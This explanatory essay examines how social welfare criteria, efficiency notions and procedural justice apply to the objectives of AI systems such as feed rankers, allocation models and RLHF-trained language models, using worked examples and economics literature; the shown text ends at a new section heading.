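# Writing a social welfare criterion into an AI system's objective

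## Objectives, social welfare and allocative efficiency

A social welfare criterion is an explicit statement of what makes one outcome better than another for the people it affects. Economists use such criteria to compare taxes, public projects and ways of running a market. They can also be applied to an AI system, because it has an objective, which is a quantity that its developers train or program it to maximize. The company or public body that runs the system chooses that quantity. On social media it consists mostly of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Writing a welfare criterion into the objective means supplementing or replacing such quantities with a measure of how well people fare. Attention, money or goods then go where they do the most good according to that criterion.

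Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes why the choice of objective is contentious. An AI system maximises one measurable thing, but it affects people who want different things, so nearly every system produces winners and losers. To judge the system, somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

An AI system with a list of harms to avoid still needs a way to choose among the remaining options. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about recommender systems, the software that selects and orders content for each user. It says that a news recommender should not promote false information, but that this rule does not help it choose among the remaining stories.

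### How a feed computes a score

When a user opens the For You timeline, X (formerly Twitter) assembles it in four stages. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, ranks them, filters out those that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these stages through the code that X released in 2025.

The objective sits in the ranking stage. For each candidate post, a model predicts the probability *p* that this viewer will take each of several actions. The system multiplies every probability by a weight *w*, adds the products and sorts the posts by the total:

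S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 reduced the reply weight to 5.0. The table shows how this change alone can affect two posts, using invented predictions and keeping the other two weights at their 2023 values.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
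|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.188 | 0.145 |
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.130 |

The political argument ranks first under the older weight and the photograph ranks first under the newer one, although the viewer, the posts and the predictions are the same. Li and Gao make the same distinction between predicting what a user will do, which is forecasting, and setting the weights, which is a judgement by the platform. They also point out that a weighted sum fixes how much of one action can make up for a lack of another. With weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to a post's score as 27 points of like probability, so a post that nobody will answer can still rise on likes alone.

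The weights reflect how common each action is as well as how much it is valued, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of X's released code and a weaker source than the academic papers. A rare action has a tiny probability, so it needs a large weight to have much effect on the total. The same applies to unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, which carry negative weights.

Other platforms use the same construction. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a member will linger on a post beyond a set time, and whether the member will like, comment or share, then combines the predictions using weights. Instagram's score is also mainly a weighted sum, though the deployed version multiplies some groups of terms. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that Meta sets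 Instagram's weights by an automated search on live traffic for the values that most improve a few company metrics. They name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visits and retention. With this method, people choose which metrics the weights should serve instead of deciding directly what a reply is worth.

The main terms in all of these sums are actions the viewer might take. The sums account for whether the viewer is better off afterwards only as far as those actions reveal it, which they do imperfectly. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking, so a high prediction reflects the viewer's habits as well as the merits of the post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when users re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the new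 order was uncorrelated with the engagement order.

Outsiders can rarely read an objective directly. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's 2025 code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release. The August 2026 release added the parameters that weigh different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

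### Systems that allocate goods and systems that answer questions

Two other kinds of system raise the same issue. One kind allocates a scarce good, such as a job, a loan or a university place. Kasy writes the typical objective as the average of

h(X) · (Y − c)

where X is what the system knows about an applicant, h(X) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, Y is the outcome the operator cares about, and c is a threshold. For a bank, Y might be repayment. Since nobody knows Y in advance, the system predicts it and says yes to every applicant whose prediction clears the threshold. If there are only so many places, it takes the highest predictions until the places run out. What the loan would do for the applicant's life appears nowhere in the expression, unless the operator puts it into Y.

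The other kind is a language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Developers commonly adjust such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted grades. The objective is the graders' predicted approval. It does not include the approval of people who are affected by an answer but never see it. The graders' tastes shape the answers that all of the model's many users get, although a chatbot does not hand out a fixed stock of anything.

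### Social welfare functions, efficiency and externalities

A social welfare function is a formula that combines each person's welfare into one score for the group. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ measures how well person i is doing. Whoever specifies the function must decide whom to include, such as citizens, residents, all living people, future generations or animals. They must also decide what V measures, which could be legal rights, resources, the options a person really has, or the satisfaction of that person's own preferences. The simplest F adds up the Vs.

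For a small change in policy, the effect on the total is the sum of each person's gain or loss multiplied by a welfare weight, the number that says how much a gain to that person counts:

dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ

The framework suits many political views, but Kasy notes that it excludes libertarian positions, under which an outcome is just if it came about through private property and voluntary exchange, regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare.

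Economists also use two notions of efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. This test avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss, so it leaves most disputes unresolved. For example, an outcome in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient if giving any of it up would make the owner worse off. Allocative efficiency is stricter. It requires resources to go to the uses that create the most total value, by a stated measure. Calculating that total requires a common unit for different people's gains, and most of the disagreement is about which unit to use.

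A total can also go wrong by leaving people out. An externality is an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation for it. If a viewer enjoys a post that spreads a rumour about a neighbour, a score built from the viewer's likely reactions omits the effect on the neighbour. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) give surveillance and unfair discrimination as examples of harmful externalities, and a research tool whose benefits to society far exceed its developer's gains as an example of a positive one. In their view, harmful externalities need not fall to zero, and a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having as long as the decision takes the displaced workers into account.

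### One heater and two people

Suppose a city has one spare heater during a cold spell and a system must give it to Ana or Ben. Ana is well off, her house is warm, and she would pay €400 to heat a garden room she uses occasionally. Ben is poor and his boiler has failed. He would pay €60, which is all he can spare.

"Give it to whoever values it most" sounds like a complete instruction, but the answer depends on the measure:

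- By willingness to pay, the heater is worth €400 to Ana and €60 to Ben, so Ana gets it.
- By need, measured as the hours each person would otherwise spend in a room below 16 degrees this week, the figures might be 5 for Ana and 120 for Ben, so Ben gets it.

Ben's bid is low because he has little money, and it barely reflects how cold he is. An operator could keep the euro figures and correct for this with welfare weights. Ben would then get the heater if a euro of benefit to him counted more than 400/60, or about 6.7, times as much as a euro of benefit to Ana. Below that ratio, Ana would still get it. Adding the euros without weights counts a euro of benefit the same for both. Kasy observes that some models in law and economics do this, so that an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as one for a starving person, and he calls the result very anti-egalitarian.

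Pareto efficiency does not determine who should get the heater. If no money can change hands, giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben are both Pareto efficient, and only leaving it in the warehouse is inefficient.

There is still a serious case for following willingness to pay, but it depends on compensating whoever loses out. Suppose Ben receives the heater and would happily sell it to Ana for €200, a price she would happily pay. Both would gain from the sale, and the heater would end up in the garden room. On this view, the system should follow willingness to pay, and governments should deal with poverty by giving people cash. But if the system gives Ana the heater for nothing, Ben has neither the heater nor the €200. Feeds and admissions systems rarely compensate the people who lose out, so the argument is much weaker for them than for a market.

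When an operator measures value in money and adds it up, allocative efficiency is itself a social welfare function, so it is misleading to describe the choice as one between efficiency and fairness. Korinek and Balwit show that if every person's welfare rises in a straight line with consumption, the sum of welfare is just total consumption, and maximising it ignores how that consumption is distributed. An operator who moves from money to need is changing what "efficient" means, not correcting a neutral standard, and by the new measure it is Ana's heater that goes to waste. The switch still costs €340 in willingness to pay, and an honest account of the new rule would report that figure.

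The same holds for a feed. Sorting posts by score fills the available slots with the highest possible total of weighted predicted engagement, so an engagement feed is already allocatively efficient if value means that total.

### Direct and social alignment

Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two versions. Direct alignment means a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever externalities it imposes on others. Social alignment means it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

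Two stories about a developer called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. In one, he is dismayed to find that the model also increases political polarization. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the goal he specified was narrower than what he wanted. In the other, he learns that the model has sharply increased polarization and does not change course. The system has done what he asked, and the failure is one of social alignment.

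The code could be identical in both stories, but the remedy depends on Mark. The dismayed Mark needs better measurements and a broader objective, while the indifferent Mark already has the objective he wants and will change it only in response to something outside the system. Korinek and Balwit discuss social norms, prohibitions, taxes and rules that apply to AI systems directly. A welfare criterion is therefore useful when an operator is willing to use it or others can compel them to. Kasy doubts that willingness will achieve much in companies that exist to make profits, and argues for democratic control over what AI systems maximise.

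Korinek and Balwit warn that an operator who means to be altruistic but misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. They add that society seldom has a complete ranking of outcomes. People broadly agree that saving lives is good and that discriminating against minorities is bad, but they disagree about much else, so in practice social alignment can only mean respecting the partial ranking on which there is general agreement. Because a social welfare function gives every outcome a number, anyone who writes one into an objective will rank some outcomes that people disagree about.

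### The choices in order

Kasy's framework runs from who counts, to how to measure their welfare, to how to combine it. An operator who wants a working system has decisions to make before and after those, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to specify an outcome or a procedure. The city could define the best use of the heater, or it could hold a lottery and accept the result.
2. Whose welfare counts, what it consists of, and which proxy, or measurable stand-in, will represent it. For recommenders, Stray and colleagues count content producers, platforms and non-users among those affected, as well as users.
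3. Which formula combines the welfare of different people. The plain sum is one option, and a formula that looks only at the worst-off person is another.
4. Which weights go into the formula, and who sets them. In the heater case, this is the decision on which side of 6.7 the ratio should fall.
5. Where the criterion enters the system. In a feed it could be a new term in the score, or the metric against which the operator tunes the existing weights. In a language model it could change the judgements used in training.
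6. How to allow for people who respond to the rule. Once the city allocates by need, Ana has a reason to exaggerate how cold she is.
7. How to test the result on real users, and who may change the objective afterwards.

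## Specifying an outcome or specifying a procedure

A welfare criterion can specify an outcome or a procedure. An outcome specification scores results, and the system searches for actions that raise the score. A procedure specification fixes a way of deciding, such as a market, a vote, a lottery or a set of rights that nobody may breach, and the operator accepts the result. For the city with one spare heater, "minimise the hours people spend in cold rooms" specifies an outcome, while "draw Ana's name or Ben's from a hat" specifies a procedure.

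Feeds can also be specified either way. A feed sorted by predicted engagement uses an outcome specification, because the operator chooses what to count and the ranking model predicts which posts will produce it. A feed that shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows uses a procedure, and its operator has no target for what the user ends up reading.

Specifying an outcome and specifying a procedure differ in what counts as a mistake. If the city wants to minimise cold hours and giving Ana the heater doesn't do that, the system has failed. Under a lottery, Ana's win is a mistake only if someone rigged the draw.

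### Rawls on fair procedures

The philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by how they relate to a right result. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes three cases:

- In perfect procedural justice, people know beforehand what a fair result would be, and some procedure is certain to reach it. If a group wants equal shares of a cake, one person cuts it and takes the last piece. The cutter makes the slices equal to avoid being left with a small one.
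- In imperfect procedural justice, people know what the right result would be but no procedure guarantees it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, yet a properly conducted trial can still convict an innocent person.
- In pure procedural justice, no separate standard for the right result exists. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

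*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, classes both the cake and the trial as "impure" cases because good results justify the procedure, whereas in the pure case the procedure justifies the results.

A system that makes predictions about people is usually an imperfect procedure. A bank may want to lend to everyone who will repay, but its model will misjudge some applicants. *Fair equality of chances*, a conference poster, proposes a test of whether such errors are distributed fairly. People who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. If future repayment justifies a loan, applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group. The test requires first defining the just outcome, so it helps an operator who has already chosen an outcome specification.

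Pure procedural justice differs in requiring that somebody actually carry out the procedure. Rawls points out that almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone cannot make a distribution fair. By the same reasoning, an operator who uses a model to predict how users would have voted has not held a vote. The surrounding conditions must also be fair, and in a market these include what people owned before trading.

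Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, the division of an existing stock of goods among particular people whose wants and needs are known. Nobody has a prior claim on the goods, so it is natural to share them out by need or to maximise total satisfaction. The heater is close to this case. A feed is further from it. Rawls holds that nobody can judge a distribution apart from what people did in good faith under established expectations, and people wrote the posts in a feed and built audiences under the platform's rules. However, he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his view to one company's software is only an analogy.

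A lottery is the clearest example of a pure procedure, and it suits people whose claims are equal. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) considers an employer who fills jobs by lottery. Every group would get jobs at the same rate, but the hiring would seem far from fair, because people expect an employer to consider merit. The paper concludes that fairness in distribution and fairness in procedure need separate measures.

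### The case for scoring outcomes

Results affect people's lives, and a procedure that ignores them can waste a great deal. Giving the heater to Ben prevents 120 hours in a cold room, while giving it to Ana prevents 5. A lottery prevents 62.5 hours on average, so the city gives up nearly half the possible benefit to give them equal chances.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) make a more general argument in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They show that a criterion that gives weight to anything besides people's welfare will sometimes violate the Pareto principle by ranking one outcome above another that everyone prefers to it. By welfare they mean utility, which covers everything a person cares about.

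Suppose the city awards one point for each cold hour the heater prevents, and adds 10 points if the heater goes to whoever queued first.

1. Compare two situations in which Ben gets the heater and both people are equally well off. In one, Ben was first in the queue, and the score is 130. In the other, an official picked him, and the score is 120.
2. Improve the official's version by sparing Ana and Ben one more cold hour each. Its score rises to 122.
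3. Ana and Ben both prefer the improved version, but the city's score still ranks the queue higher, by 130 to 122.

The same construction works against any such criterion, as long as the score changes smoothly when people get slightly more of some good that everyone wants. If Ana and Ben cared about the queue for its own sake, that concern would be part of their welfare, so the situations in step 1 would not leave them equally well off.

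The argument also counts against many outcome specifications. Ana and Ben would both gain if Ben sold Ana the heater for €200, but a score that counts only cold hours ranks the sale below Ben keeping it. Kaplow and Shavell name people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, as another measure that fails their test. Their result therefore supports an outcome specification only if it scores people's own welfare rather than anything else.

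Critics have attacked the scope of the result and its assumptions. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept it for a single society with one set of preferences. They object that social choice theorists also use "welfarism" for the stronger requirement that the same formula apply whatever preferences people have, and that extending the result this far takes further assumptions. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but call the point irrelevant to their purpose, because they were targeting principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime", which depend on more than welfare even within one society.

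Chang (2000) argues that fairness and the Pareto principle can coexist. For example, the city could first discard any option that everyone would swap for another available one, and then use fairness to choose among the rest. It would drop the queue as soon as the improved version became available, and would otherwise let the queue decide. This rule never leaves everyone worse off than they need to be, but it is not smooth, because an extra minute of warmth for both people is enough to reverse the choice. Kaplow and Shavell denied that Chang's own versions both avoid the conflict and rest on something besides welfare. Chang found the basis for their denial obscure.

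The theorem proves that conflicts exist but doesn't show how common they are. On a feed with millions of users, hardly any change will please everyone, so an operator is unlikely to face the conflict in its pure form. Someone who puts rights first can also accept the proof and reject the Pareto principle where it conflicts with rights. The result is most useful as a check on an operator who claims to care only about how people fare and then adds other terms to the score.

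### The case for fixing a procedure

An operator can score an outcome only with the information it holds. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that no central planner can collect it. In his example, if a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and users economise, although hardly any of them know why. Similarly, if Ana knows that her elderly mother will be sleeping in the garden room next week, she can bid more in a market without having to convince an official.

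AI systems weaken Hayek's argument somewhat because they gather and process far more information than any planning office could in 1945. But a feed's operator records clicks and viewing time, and has to guess why people clicked or watched. Prices are also flawed because they reflect what people can pay as well as what they know, which is why Ben bid only €60.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected on grounds of liberty to what he called patterned principles, which require a distribution to match some feature of people, such as merit or need. He supposed that a society starts with whatever pattern seems just, and that a million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer and the distribution no longer fits the pattern, although everyone acted voluntarily. Keeping the pattern would mean continually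 interfering with people's choices. He held that a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings justly, or if someone has put right any past injustice.

A similar thing happens when an operator decides how much exposure each group of creators should get. Users follow and share as they please, and within a week each group's exposure has drifted from its target, so the operator must keep overriding users to restore it. The analogy is weaker than it looks because Nozick assumed that the spectators owned their 25 cents outright, whereas the operator hands out slots in a recommended feed and no creator clearly owns one. Restoring a pattern also doesn't have to be very intrusive, since a predictable tax on Chamberlain's earnings leaves everyone free to buy a ticket.

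Disagreement about ends gives a further reason to fix a procedure. Suppose three people rank local news, friends' posts and comedy as the main purpose of a shared feed:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | News | Friends | Comedy |
| Ben | Friends | Comedy | News |
| Carla | Comedy | News | Friends |

One majority prefers news to friends, another prefers friends to comedy, and a third prefers comedy to news. Majority voting on pairs therefore produces a circle instead of a ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785. Korinek and Balwit use this and Kenneth Arrow's later generalisation to explain why a society cannot count on having a complete set of preferences for an AI system to follow. The three people might still agree to take turns, which would decide what the feed shows even if they never agree on which purpose is best.

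*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts are nearly always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every situation or describe it in terms that a court could check. The paper gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward does not mention vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply terms that the contract left out. The paper concludes that designers should expect objectives to be incomplete and should look for ways to give AI systems a similar outside source for the missing terms.

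They also draw on research about employees with several duties. If a firm pays employees heavily for the duty it can measure, they neglect the others, so weaker incentives can serve the firm better. A feed that heavily rewards replies has the same weakness if it doesn't measure whether people were glad of the exchange. This is a good argument against relying on a written objective alone, but a less complete one for procedures, because people also write those in advance and fail to foresee things, as they do with election rules. Many procedures do have the advantage of naming someone who can decide an unforeseen case.

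### When a market leads to an efficient outcome

The first welfare theorem in economics connects a procedure with a property of its outcome. If certain conditions hold, the outcome of a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Nobody in the market needs to aim at efficiency or know anything about other people's welfare.

In the simplest version, people only trade goods they already own. Write p for the prices and eᵢ for what person i starts with, and suppose some other allocation y made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's share of y must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought it and had money left for something better. Adding everyone together gives

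p · (y₁ + … + yₙ) > p · (e₁ + … + eₙ)

But y has to come out of the same stock of goods, so it cannot cost more than the stock. Therefore, no such y exists.

The reasoning depends on several conditions, and a feed that earns its money from advertising breaks most of them.

| Condition | An ad-funded feed |
|---|---|
| Everything that affects people's welfare has a price | Broken. Viewers pay in attention at no stated price, and nobody pays the neighbour whom a rumour harms. |
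| No buyer or seller is large enough to move prices | Broken on large platforms. The operator decides how many advertisements to show, and users cannot easily take their followers elsewhere. |
| People know what they are getting | Largely broken. A viewer learns what a post is worth only after spending time on it. |
| People choose what they prefer | Doubtful. Some users scroll for longer than they would like to. |
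| People always want a little more of something | Holds. |

Platforms auction their advertising space, and the advertisers' bids are real prices, but the viewers whose attention is for sale take no part in the auction.

A feed that breaks the conditions may still be efficient, because the theorem shows only that they are sufficient for efficiency. But its operator cannot defend it simply as the outcome of a market. Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees nothing about distribution, and an efficient market can leave Ben cold. Under the stronger assumptions of the second welfare theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome once a government has suitably redistributed what people start with. This is the formal basis for the advice to follow willingness to pay and deal with poverty through cash.

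### The AI Economist and Democratic AI

Two research projects from the early 2020s used machine learning to design rules for redistributing money. One wrote the desired outcome into the objective, and the other trained its rule to win votes.

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy. Simulated workers with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Each worker learns by trial and error to increase its own utility, which rises with income and falls with labour. A second learning system acts as the government. It sets tax rates for each income bracket, shares the revenue equally among the workers, and receives a reward of

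equality × productivity

Productivity is total income. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all incomes are the same. The score is productivity multiplied by equality. Suppose one tax schedule yields a total income of 1,000 with equality of 0.5, for a score of 500, and another yields 800 with equality of 0.7, for a score of 560. The system selects the second schedule, although total income is a fifth lower. The designers chose to multiply the two terms, without input from the simulated workers, so a small percentage rise in equality makes up for an equal percentage fall in income.

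Zheng and colleagues report that, in simulation, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the baselines, which included a well-known formula associated with the economist Emmanuel Saez. This advantage held even though the simulated workers learned to game the taxes. In experiments with human participants, the learned taxes achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez formula. Simulated workers are therefore useful for exploring rules, but a rule's advantage in simulation may shrink once people respond to it.

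Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind took another route in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Groups of four people played an investment game in which they started with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew, and a redistribution rule then shared it out. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played and voted under various rules.
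2. They trained simulated players to imitate the contributions and the votes.
3. They trained a redistribution rule to win as many votes as possible from the simulated players.
4. They had new groups of people play under the learned rule and a rival rule, and then vote between them.

The learned rule won majority votes against rules that people had designed, including equal shares and payment in proportion to contributions. It partly corrected the unequal starting sums and penalised players who kept their money while benefiting from others' contributions, though nobody had specified either as a goal.

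The designers nevertheless made many normative choices before any vote took place. They decided that only the players would vote, that each vote would count equally and that a majority would win. They also set the starting sums, and when one rich player faces several poorer ones, a rule that favours the poorer players can win on their votes alone. A vote also doesn't show how strongly a player prefers a rule, so three players who mildly prefer it outvote one who strongly objects. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority.

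Democratic AI is also less purely procedural than its name suggests. During training, votes were a quantity to maximise, much like engagement, and they came from simulated players. On Rawls's view, only the later votes by real people could give the result any legitimacy.

Later work has mixed the two approaches. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained a rule to maximise the players' total return. Studying the learned rule helped them write a similar one that they could explain, and players preferred it. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues replaced the AI Economist's workers with language models playing people of varied incomes and backgrounds, and reported further gains in welfare when these simulated citizens voted periodically. Neither result shows that a voting rule would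 work among real citizens with more at stake than a game.

### Positions in between

An operator can follow the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit propose, scoring outcomes only where society agrees about them. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing how to rank B against C. On a feed, A might be a page without scams, while B and C are pages with different scams. The system must choose A if it can, and otherwise may choose either B or C.

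The size of this agreed area depends on how much agreement the operator requires. Relaxing the standard from universal to near-universal agreement adds comparisons but overrules a few dissenters. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a worldwide platform would have fewer binding comparisons than a club's noticeboard. The main weakness of the approach for feeds is that, after removing scams, the operator still has to rank news against friends' posts, and the partial ordering doesn't compare them. Sometimes people agree that the operator should be free to decide. Where any choice will be contentious, Korinek and Balwit leave the matter to governance.

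Another intermediate position maximises welfare within rights. If W is the welfare score and R is the set of actions that breach nobody's rights, the system solves

maximise W(x), with x in R

The city could have the system minimise cold hours under the constraint that it never reads a resident's thermostat without permission. The system would then refuse an unauthorised reading however many cold hours it saved, whereas under a penalty equal to 50 cold hours it would take a reading that saved 51. Korinek and Balwit note that designers can add such moral considerations to a welfare function as negative weights, but that the right weights are hard to determine. They also describe rights as a common way for a society to express a partial ordering, since rights settle certain entitlements and leave people free to disagree about the rest.

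Chang recalls a finding by the economist Amartya Sen that liberal rights can lead to outcomes everyone would prefer to avoid, even when everyone respects those rights. Letting people waive a right prevents some of these outcomes. For example, Ben may be happy to share his thermostat readings if they help him get the heater.

In a third group of accounts, the aim is agreement on the process that sets the objective. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, argue that designers owe a justification to the people their systems affect, and that people with different beliefs about value may still accept principles that come from a fair process. Those principles become the target for alignment. The process might let affected groups help set the weights, and the system could still maximise a score.

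LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that agreement on a process addresses only one source of misalignment, the conflict over whose interests count. The chosen objective may still rely on a poor proxy, and the people who agreed to it may be unable to see what the system is doing. Predictive policing, one of LaCroix's examples, illustrates both problems. Suppose a city's residents agreed after a fair debate to send patrols where crime is most likely. The system would probably learn from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. More patrols would lead to more arrests in the same districts, which would then seem to justify still more patrols.

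LaCroix also doubts that any real institution can have completely fair procedures, given differences in power, expertise and access to information. This is a reason to expect less of a fair process, but hardly a reason to do without one. An operator who takes this doubt seriously would use a fair process to choose the objective, and would also check the proxies and open the system to outside inspection.

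### Comparing the two specifications

The table sets out the typical practical differences, but a well-designed procedure can do better than a careless outcome specification on any of these points.

| | Outcome specification | Procedure specification |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A measure of every affected person's welfare, or a proxy for it, and a forecast of what each action will do to it | Enough to run the rules and check that people followed them. A market or vote also relies on what participants know. |
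| Tolerance of disagreement | Low, since the score ranks every result, including those people disagree about | Higher, since people can accept a lottery or a vote without agreeing on ends, though they may dispute who takes part |
| Predictability | The operator knows the aim, but the system may reach it by unexpected means | Everyone can know the steps in advance, but nobody knows the result |
| Ease of correction | Changing a weight is quick once someone has noticed the error, though the effects can be hard to foresee | Changing the rules takes longer if people have relied on them, but appeals can correct single cases |
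| Exposure to gaming | People misreport whatever the score counts, and the system itself may exploit a poor proxy | People exploit the rules, for example by entering a lottery twice or voting strategically |

Gaming is also easier to detect in some systems than in others. Someone who posts forty times a day to stay at the top of a chronological feed is easy to spot, and a limit on posting would stop them. A creator who learns which phrases raise the predicted number of replies may look just like one whose posts people enjoy. Some procedures, including certain auctions, remove the incentive to misreport, but only while the participants' circumstances match the design's assumptions.

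## Deciding what counts as welfare and measuring it

An operator who wants a system to produce good outcomes must decide what makes things go better for a person, then find a way to measure it. Suppose Ana opens a video app intending to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour. Whether the operator should count that hour as good for her depends on which account of welfare it adopts.

### Five accounts of individual welfare

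On a revealed-preference account, people's choices show what is good for them. Ana could have stopped at any time and didn't, so on this account the hour was worth more to her than anything else she could have done. The operator already has the data, in its logs of clicks and viewing time, and doesn't have to judge whether people chose well. But choices are a poor guide to welfare when people act on impulse, don't know what they will get, or have no decent alternative. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the operator to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes someone will move the bowl.

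A stated-preference account relies on what people say they want. The operator needs data such as survey answers, clicks on a "not interested" button, or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. But people sometimes give the answer that sounds best, and they can be wrong about what they will enjoy. Their wishes also conflict. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) lists what young adults wanted from a news feed, including political balance, accuracy, restraint with inflammatory material, useful information and entertainment. An accurate report of a massacre meets some of these wishes and fails others, so the operator still has to weigh them.

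Reflective preference is what someone would want after thinking it over with good information. To estimate it, the operator could show Ana her viewing history the next morning and ask which videos she would keep. It could also give a sample of users time to deliberate and train a model to predict their conclusions. These methods remove many errors of impulse, but the operator is guessing at choices most users never made, and its own idea of a thoughtful person can easily influence the guess. Ana may also forget by morning how tired she was and undervalue an hour of silliness.

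Reported well-being covers how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. The data would come from asking people at random moments how they feel, or from regularly asking them to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The answers can show that something people eagerly choose is making them miserable. Life satisfaction is poorly suited to ranking individual posts, because one evening's videos barely affect it. Mood is more responsive, but a report about a war may make Ana sad even though she is glad to know about it.

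A capability account, which Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, measures welfare by what people are really able to do and be. For the heater, that means whether Ben can keep warm. For a feed, it might mean whether Ana can find reliable local news, keep up with friends and stop watching when she wants to. The operator needs facts about people's circumstances, which a platform rarely holds. One reason to collect them is that people adapt to hardship, so Ben may say he is content after years in a cold flat. The main objection is that somebody has to draw up the list of capabilities, and the people it covers may disagree with it.

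Some designers instead use "thick" values, which are ideals with specific content, such as loyalty or care for nature, rather than bare records of what someone preferred. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which researchers have tested in many populations. The method needs a complete set of values, because an incomplete set hides what a feed gives up. It also needs labels showing which values each post expresses, and each user's priorities among those values. A simple version scores each post by adding up the values it expresses, weighted by the user's priorities. If Ana gives care for nature a weight of 3 and tradition a weight of 1, a post that expresses only care for nature outranks one that expresses only tradition. But a user's priorities in life may differ from their priorities when reading. For example,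 someone who cares about tolerance may want to see intolerant posts in order to answer them.

### Whose welfare enters the score

Viewers' welfare is the easiest to measure. Creators' welfare is harder, since a platform records their views and earnings but not their hours of work or the abuse they receive. A feed also has a fixed number of slots, so showing one musician more means showing another less. Giving a newcomer another musician's slot benefits creators as a group if the slot matters more to the newcomer, and it benefits viewers if the exposure keeps the newcomer making music they will enjoy later.

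Advertisers' bids show how much money a slot is worth to them, but part of that value may come from sales taken from a rival. An objective that includes the winning bid but not the rival's loss overstates the benefit.

A system's logs don't record how it affects people who never use it. Suppose a navigation app sends 300 drivers a day down a residential street, saving each of them two minutes, or 600 minutes in total. If 80 residents each spend ten extra minutes a day waiting to cross the road, they lose 800 minutes. The app's data would show the drivers' gain, but only a measurement on the street would show the residents' loss.

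Leaving out former users causes a related problem. If the 20 unhappiest people in a group of 100 quit, average satisfaction among the remaining users rises even though nobody is better off. An operator can avoid this by choosing the group before a change and tracking everyone in it, including those who leave.

### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

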